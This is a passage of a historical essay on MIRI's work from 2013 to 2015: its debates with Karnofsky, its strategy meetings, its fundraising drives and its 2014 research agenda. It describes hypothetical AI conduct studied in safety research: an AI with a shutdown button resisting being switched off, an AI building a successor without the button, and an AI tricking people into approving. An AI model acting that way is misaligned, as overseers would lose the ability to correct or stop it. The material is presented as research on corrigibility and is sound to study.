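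### Karnofsky's adjustment and MIRI's reply

The April 2013 newsletter reported a dispute with Holden Karnofsky that began with GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Karnofsky objected to donors ranking charities by a rough estimate of the good each dollar does. He thought they should be wary of estimates based on little evidence. By the same reasoning, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5.

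Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist, worked out the mathematics. If experience suggests that the value of charitable actions follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone estimates a new action's value at X with an error whose standard deviation is s, the best combined guess is X/(1 + s²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, and with an error of 10 it shrinks to about 0.1. If the error is always as large as the claim, a claim of 100 shrinks to about 0.01, so the larger claim is worth less. This was Karnofsky's answer to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless paid a few dollars.

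MIRI and Steven Kaas replied in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. They accepted that high estimates are often flukes, but warned that a careful estimate may already allow for this, in which case the adjustment counts the same doubt twice. They objected mainly to the bell curve, which makes a value ten standard deviations above average about 10²² times less likely than an average one, and so virtually rules out exceptional charities before anyone looks at the evidence.

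They then tried a simpler model, in which an estimate is either right or worthless. Anna Salamon had estimated that a dollar of research on AI risk would save eight lives, or roughly ten cents a life. International aid cost about $1,000 a life. Counting only people alive today, aid would be the better choice if the chance that Salamon was right was below about 1 in 10,000. To test whether anyone could be that sure she was wrong, they suggested imagining a magical coin that always lands heads if large future losses are real and preventable, and is otherwise fair. A person who would change their mind after dozens of heads does not really hold such an extreme view.

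The reply is convincing against the bell curve but less so in favor of MIRI. It suggested that cutting Salamon's estimate by "a few orders of magnitude" might not matter, but a cut of three orders would use up most of the argument's margin. The argument would then have to count future generations, whose enormous numbers raise Karnofsky's original worry again. The reply also left open whether MIRI's own work would help.

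### The strategy conversation of October 2013

Karnofsky called a meeting on that question for 27 October 2013. He brought Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, to meet Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript with a list of disagreements. Steinhardt drafted the list, and when Yudkowsky felt it misstated his views, he wrote his own side.

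The longest argument was about whether safety has to be part of an AI's design from the start. Yudkowsky thought that many components could be black boxes, but not the part that controls how the system changes itself, where one error could permanently alter its goals. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a system. He also thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust.

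Yudkowsky replied that he trusted statistical guarantees only for cases like those tested, and that no test would have covered a superintelligence's situation. He imagined an AI that makes people smile by making them happy, until it is powerful enough to cover the universe with pictures of smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, since an AI with such a crude view of happiness would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand happiness perfectly well, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. A system can notice false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal.

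Steinhardt's best response was that an AI that predicts people would need a concept of what they actually want, but he conceded that nothing would connect this concept to the AI's actions. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would form the right concept, because the natural concept for predicting approval includes every way of tricking people into approving.

Karnofsky agreed that the problems were extremely hard, and for that reason wanted to leave many of them until more advanced AI tools could help. Yudkowsky feared that there would be too little time by then, and that tools powerful enough to help would not be safe. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a system that only answered questions was fairly plausible. Yudkowsky said that a system without goals might take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI.

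Amodei attributed the disagreement to different views on how hard it would be to see what an AI was doing internally. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if Friendly AI proved easier than he expected, transparency would probably be the reason. But he expected developers to pursue performance first and understanding second. Steinhardt thought the two advanced together, because programmers have to debug their systems.

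Later developments favor Steinhardt and Amodei on the kind of AI people would build. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Language models based on them now answer questions in plain English. Yudkowsky's view of transparency has held up better, since companies released these models long before anyone could explain their internal workings in much detail. Developers also use them as agents that pursue goals, so they are not clearly the goal-free system he thought so difficult.

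The group also disagreed about academics. Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI did not try to break them the way computer security experts would. Karnofsky thought these people weren't taking the subject seriously yet. He thought academics mainly lacked the habit of choosing problems by importance. He also thought MIRI should aim for a field the size of string theory because its team was too small. Amodei pointed out that Yudkowsky was judging other people's ability only by their work on Friendly AI, which was circular. Yudkowsky said he was reporting what he saw and had no firm theory of the cause.

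Steinhardt and Amodei believed academics could formalize a problem themselves, given only a clear description in English. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem first. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind a safety issue, while Yudkowsky thought it hard.

In *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014), Steinhardt said that MIRI's main difficulty with other researchers might be its culture and way of communicating. He would have started from familiar software failures and the spread of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted an article along those lines, but some people weren't excited by the approach. In an email exchange (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014), Karnofsky acknowledged that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous"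 about the value of the far future, because he found his views hard to convey.

### Talks, a book and an open letter

Muehlhauser told the October meeting that engaging academics was already a large part of his job. That month's newsletter had announced two talks on the workshop mathematics, by Paul Christiano at Harvard on 15 October and Yudkowsky at MIT on 17 October. Yudkowsky told the group that when he spoke to someone at MIT about a technical question, the conversation soon turned to why anyone would want an AI's goals to stay the same. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that he still had to argue for why a problem mattered even when it was precise.

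The same issue reported that MIRI's document production team was helping to prepare *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for publication. MIRI also hosted Bostrom at UC Berkeley on his book tour in 2014 and ran an online reading group on the book. It called the book the best available summary of the problem the institute existed to solve.

In other issues, Muehlhauser invited academics to MIRI. In *MIRI's April 2014 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2014) encouraged "curious" academics to apply for future workshops, although the next workshop was only for veterans.

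Other organizations made the biggest advances in attracting academic attention. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new group concerned with the same risks as MIRI, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. In the February issue Muehlhauser reported that leading AI scientists had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. He added that Elon Musk had given $10 million for such research, which the Future of Life Institute would distribute in grants. The letter cited several of MIRI's papers, which were MIRI's clearest contribution to it.

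In its review of 2014, MIRI wrote that its own outreach had declined, while public discussion of its concerns had "massively increased", mostly through the efforts of others. When Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, he answered questions online as So8res. He expected his biggest change to be more engagement with mainstream academics, and said that he had many opportunities that Muehlhauser had not had a year earlier.

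## Fundraisers, hiring and the 2014 technical agenda

MIRI depended almost entirely on private donors and raised much of its money in two drives a year, in summer and winter. In each drive, a few large donors promised to match other gifts up to a set total.

### How a drive worked

The July 2013 issue is a typical opening appeal. MIRI told subscribers that "several major donors" would match every gift made by 15 August, up to $200,000, so the drive could bring in $400,000. MIRI's *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013), the blog version of the appeal, named the donors as Jaan Tallinn (a founder of Skype), Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev.

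MIRI then listed the year's accomplishments, starting with its new name and going on to six research papers, six analyses for the blog, an ebook and the April workshop. It said it planned to hold workshops in September and December, publish more of Yudkowsky's writing on open problems, release two more ebooks, and prepare offices and a fund for a future research team.

MIRI mostly kept these promises, though not always quickly. Both workshops took place, and one of the ebooks was out by December. The other was a collection of Yudkowsky's Less Wrong essays, known as the Sequences. MIRI listed it among its plans in four of the five fundraisers between December 2012 and December 2014, and released it in March 2015.

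The next stage was a progress report. No August 2013 issue survives, but the January 2013 issue has one for the previous drive, which had raised $93,000 of its $115,000 target. In December the Singularity Institute had told subscribers that the drive would end on 5 January. In the progress report, dated 9 January, MIRI gave the deadline as 20 January and did not mention the change. The drive had apparently been at least $22,000 short of its target when the first deadline passed. In March Muehlhauser announced that it had met its goal after 45 days, again without mentioning the extension.

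The summer 2013 drive reached its goal on its last evening. According to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013), MIRI announced on Facebook at 8:45 that evening that it was $555 short, and Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later.

| Drive | Deadline | Most that donors would match | Terms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2012 | 20 January 2013, extended from 5 January | $115,000 | 1:1, from eight donors | $230,000 in all |
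| Summer 2013 | 15 August 2013 | $200,000 | 1:1, from four donors | $400,000 in all |
| Winter 2013 | 15 January 2014 | $250,000 | 1:1 from Peter Thiel, or 3:1 for new large donors | Finished three weeks early |
| Summer 2014 | 15 August 2014 | $200,000 | 1:1, from Tallinn, Schwall and Edwin Evans | More than $400,000 in all, from 116 donors |
| Winter 2014 | 10 January 2015 | $100,000 | 1:1 from Thiel | $200,000 in all, from 83 donors |

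The winter 2013 terms were the most generous. Thiel, an investor and longtime supporter of the institute, offered $3 for every dollar from donors who gave at least $5,000 and had previously given less than $5,000 in total. Donors could qualify by pledging $834 a month for six months, or half that if their employer matched gifts. MIRI wrote in *MIRI’s Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013) that it did not expect to use up Thiel's $250,000 unless many people took the 3:1 offer.

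It used up the money before the end of December, and its accounts for that fundraising year show exactly $250,000 from Thiel. The total including donors' own gifts is less clear. It would have been about $333,000 if every gift had qualified for the 3:1 match, with donors giving about $83,000 of that, and $500,000 if none had.

### Whether matching raised extra money

MIRI ended each of these appeals by telling donors they had a "better than usual" chance to help. That was true only if the match made a gift worth more than it would have been at another time, which some donors doubted.

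A reader on Less Wrong had raised this doubt before the newsletter began, during a drive for $125,000. The reader pointed out that the matching donors were regular supporters, and asked why they wouldn't donate any unclaimed money after the deadline. One of the donors replied with a plan for $1,100 of the matching fund. If the drive reached only 80% of its target, the institute would get 80% of the $1,100, and the rest would pay for a party. This made the $1,100 conditional on the drive's result, though the donor called the plan "totally non-binding".

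Another reply was that small gifts allowed the institute to accept more from its largest donors. Under US tax rules, a public charity has to show that it has broad public support, and most of what a very large donor gives doesn't count toward this. This is a good reason to want small gifts, but it applies whether or not anyone matches them.

MIRI's clearest answer came in a footnote to its *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014). Thiel had pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 only if other donors matched it, so MIRI set the goal at $100,000 instead of presenting the whole $250,000 as a match. Muehlhauser also offered to talk by phone with donors who wondered whether their money would do more good elsewhere. MIRI did not explain in its announcements of the other four drives what would have happened to unclaimed matching money. Every drive reached its limit, so no matching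 money went unclaimed.

GiveWell argued that even a matching offer that is truly conditional has a drawback, because a donor who responds to it has let the matching funder influence the choice of charity. Something like this happened in December 2013. When MIRI had nearly exhausted Thiel's matching offer, it suggested that people happy to support either MIRI or CFAR, its former training program, should now give to CFAR, which was running its own fundraiser. At least one regular MIRI donor did so after the match ran out.

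The drives' totals also included some money that would probably have come anyway. MIRI counted each monthly pledge as six months of donations, even when the donor already gave every month. One such donor, who gave $1,000 a month, said in the comments on *MIRI’s 2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013) that Muehlhauser had counted $6,000 toward the total. Another reader gave $5,000 in the winter by "borrowing" from contributions planned for later years. The deadlines clearly persuaded people to give sooner, but the totals don't measure how much new money the matching attracted.

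MIRI used the drives to learn where its donors got their news. In summer 2014 it announced the drive first on its blog, then to readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction, then in the newsletter and finally on Less Wrong, waiting a few days each time. A donor complained in the comments on *MIRI’s 2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014) that the drive was announced on Less Wrong only a week before it ended, when it was not yet halfway to its goal. Another reader then saw the total jump from about $80,000 to about $190,000 while the number of donors rose from 99 to 104, so a few large gifts must have made up most of the increase.

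In a survey for MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), 21 of about 35 people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 said they had first come across the institute through Yudkowsky's posts on Less Wrong or on *Overcoming Bias*, an earlier blog. About half of those surveyed mentioned excitement about the new technical research as a reason for giving. MIRI concluded that it was very hard to win donors who had not already encountered its ideas at length, which suggests that the newsletter was better at keeping donors than at finding them.

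### From donations to researchers

MIRI's largest gift of the period, made outside any newsletter appeal, came in 2013 from Jed McCaleb, a founder of the payment network Ripple. He gave $525,000 in XRP, Ripple's currency, almost a third of the roughly $1.66 million MIRI raised between March 2013 and February 2014. XRP's value was volatile, but MIRI had sold about a quarter of the donation for $227,000 by late March 2014. Muehlhauser later wrote that the donation had let the research program grow sooner than planned.

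In the March 2014 issue, Muehlhauser announced four new researchers, two of whom would work on Friendly AI: Benja Fallenstein, who had taken part in the workshops, and Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google. Soares had earlier become an unpaid associate of MIRI while keeping his job. When a reader asked why he didn't stay at Google and donate his salary, he said he already gave MIRI a fair portion of it and wasn't yet confident that his research would be worth more. A year later he was working for MIRI full time and had written twelve papers, nine as the main author.

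In its review of 2014, MIRI wrote that it now had four full-time technical researchers "instead of just one". Two of the three new researchers joined in 2014, and the third, Patrick LaVictoire, joined in March 2015. LaVictoire had worked on the cooperation paper and made the donation that completed the winter 2013 drive. Muehlhauser admitted that the research program had grown less than he had hoped, and blamed a shortage of staff to run new recruitment efforts.

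MIRI also raised less than it had hoped. Its "stretch" goal was $1.7 million for the year from March 2014, and it raised $1,237,557 in calendar 2014, about half of it through the two matching drives. Another $175,000 came from a one-day event for charities in Silicon Valley, including about $63,000 in prizes and matching funds from people who would not normally give to MIRI. Excluding McCaleb's gifts, donations grew slightly from 2013.

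According to the review, MIRI fell short because, shortly after setting the goal, it decided to focus on recruiting instead of fundraising. This is only partly convincing, because MIRI set the goal around the start of April and still listed heavy fundraising among its three main goals in June.

### Why MIRI wrote an agenda

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) included that June list and gave two reasons for writing an overview of the research. One was demand from outside MIRI. Other groups, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had been persuading AI researchers to take the dangers seriously, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, had been talking to researchers at conferences. MIRI had heard that some of these researchers were now asking, "What could my students and I do about it?" The plan gave no names or numbers, so it is hard to know how many were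 asking.

MIRI's other reason, which it knew more about, was that people who hadn't followed the research for a long time could rarely contribute much at its workshops. They needed better tutorials and more time to think. MIRI therefore separated research from teaching. It would invite mainly veterans to research workshops and prepare tutorials for everyone else. It would also fund MIRIx groups, where mathematicians and computer scientists could meet independently to study the problems. There were eight groups in July 2014 and thirteen, in five countries, by December.

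The plan put hiring for MIRI first, even where it conflicted with building a wider field, because MIRI believed it was the only place offering full-time jobs in this research. In its review the following year, MIRI described its core goal since early 2013 as helping to create a new field. An agenda could help with both hiring and field-building, but the later description makes the strategy sound less focused on MIRI's own staff than it had been.

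Subscribers learned of the agenda gradually. In July 2014 MIRI told donors that it was writing it. In October Muehlhauser reported a late draft, and on 1 December MIRI expected to release the overview that month. It must have done so, because its annual review lists the overview among its 2014 publications. A few of the supporting papers followed in early 2015. In the March issue MIRI (2015) announced a web page for the agenda, an annotated bibliography and a major update to its research guide, which tells students what to read for each topic.

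### What the agenda proposed

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the overview, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". They asked how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to keep it open to correction if those goals are wrong, and how to specify the right goals. Six other papers covered particular problems in more detail.

| Aim | Supporting paper | Main question |
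| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable agents | "Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models" | How can an agent learn about a world that is larger than it is and contains it? |
| | "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" | How should an agent judge actions it will not take, when its own code settles what it will do? |
| | "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty" | How likely should an agent consider a logical claim it has not worked out? |
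| | "Vingean Reflection" | How can an agent trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot predict? |
| Correctable agents | "Corrigibility" | How can we build an agent that does not resist being changed or shut down? |
| Goals | "The Value Learning Problem" | How can an agent learn what people want from examples? |

The workshops had already produced work on trusting successors and on logical uncertainty. "Corrigibility" took up a problem that the newsletter had hardly touched. An AI with a shutdown button has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it if the AI expects to achieve more of its goal by continuing to work. Rewarding the AI heavily for shutting down would instead give it a reason to get the button pressed.

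One proposal was to make the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. If it expects a score of 10 when nobody presses the button and 2 when somebody does, its makers add a bonus of 8 to the second case, and adjust the bonus whenever the expectations change. The AI then has no reason to prevent the press or to cause it. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it might build a successor without one if that were slightly more convenient. Soares, Fallenstein and their coauthors found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

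Soares and Fallenstein used a comparison with chess to defend starting with theory long before anyone could build such a system. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly. No machine beat the world champion until 1997, but by then programmers had long known what they were trying to approximate. Nobody had a comparable description of a safe and highly intelligent AI. They argued that if we couldn't say how to build one even with unlimited computing power, we did not yet understand the problem.

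The weak point is the assumption that people would build advanced AI by approximating an ideal they understood. They have instead built it by training neural networks, and a theory of ideal reasoning is little help in working out what such a network has learned. That makes it harder to see how solutions to these particular problems would have been used, though it doesn't refute the claim that safety requires understanding.

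### Outside assessment and MIRI's later priorities

The best-known outside assessment of MIRI's research came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Muehlhauser had by then joined. It gave MIRI $500,000 while expressing "strong reservations" about the research, and published a long explanation because donors had found MIRI's work hard to judge.

In its fundraiser that autumn, MIRI told donors that the grant was not a full endorsement and discussed some of the disagreements. One sympathetic reader thought the reviewers might have given too much weight to solutions. This reader saw MIRI's main contribution as stating the problems in technical terms, after which some of them might turn out to be fairly easy. The reader also found some of MIRI's papers unclear, which is a serious fault in work meant to attract newcomers.

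Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017, awarding MIRI $3.75 million over three years after a machine learning researcher outside MIRI gave a very favorable review of "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper on logical uncertainty, one of the agenda's topics. By June 2022 it had given MIRI almost $15 million in all. The review and the larger grants don't settle whether the agenda as a whole could make AI safer.

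MIRI lost confidence in technical research as the way to prevent a catastrophe. In 2017 it began a separate program that involved more engineering and kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it announced that this program had largely failed. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, ranked policy first among its objectives, communication second and research third. He explained that MIRI now thought research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time.

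MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and has a small team studying how governments could enforce one. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is nearly the reverse of MIRI's June 2014 plan, which was to leave most public outreach to groups with university affiliations and famous advisers and concentrate on technical work.

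### The handover in 2015

Muehlhauser announced on 6 May 2015 that he was leaving to become a research analyst at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy was then based. Soares became executive director on 1 June, less than six months after MIRI released the agenda he had helped write. In July, Rob Bensinger, who had written several of MIRI's analyses in 2014, introduced himself to subscribers as the newsletter's new writer.

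That summer Soares organized his first drive around a series of funding targets, the highest $6 million, and explained what MIRI would do at each. In *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser* (2015) he wrote that donors could "collectively decide" how quickly the institute grew. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 people, more than any earlier one, according to Soares's *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015).
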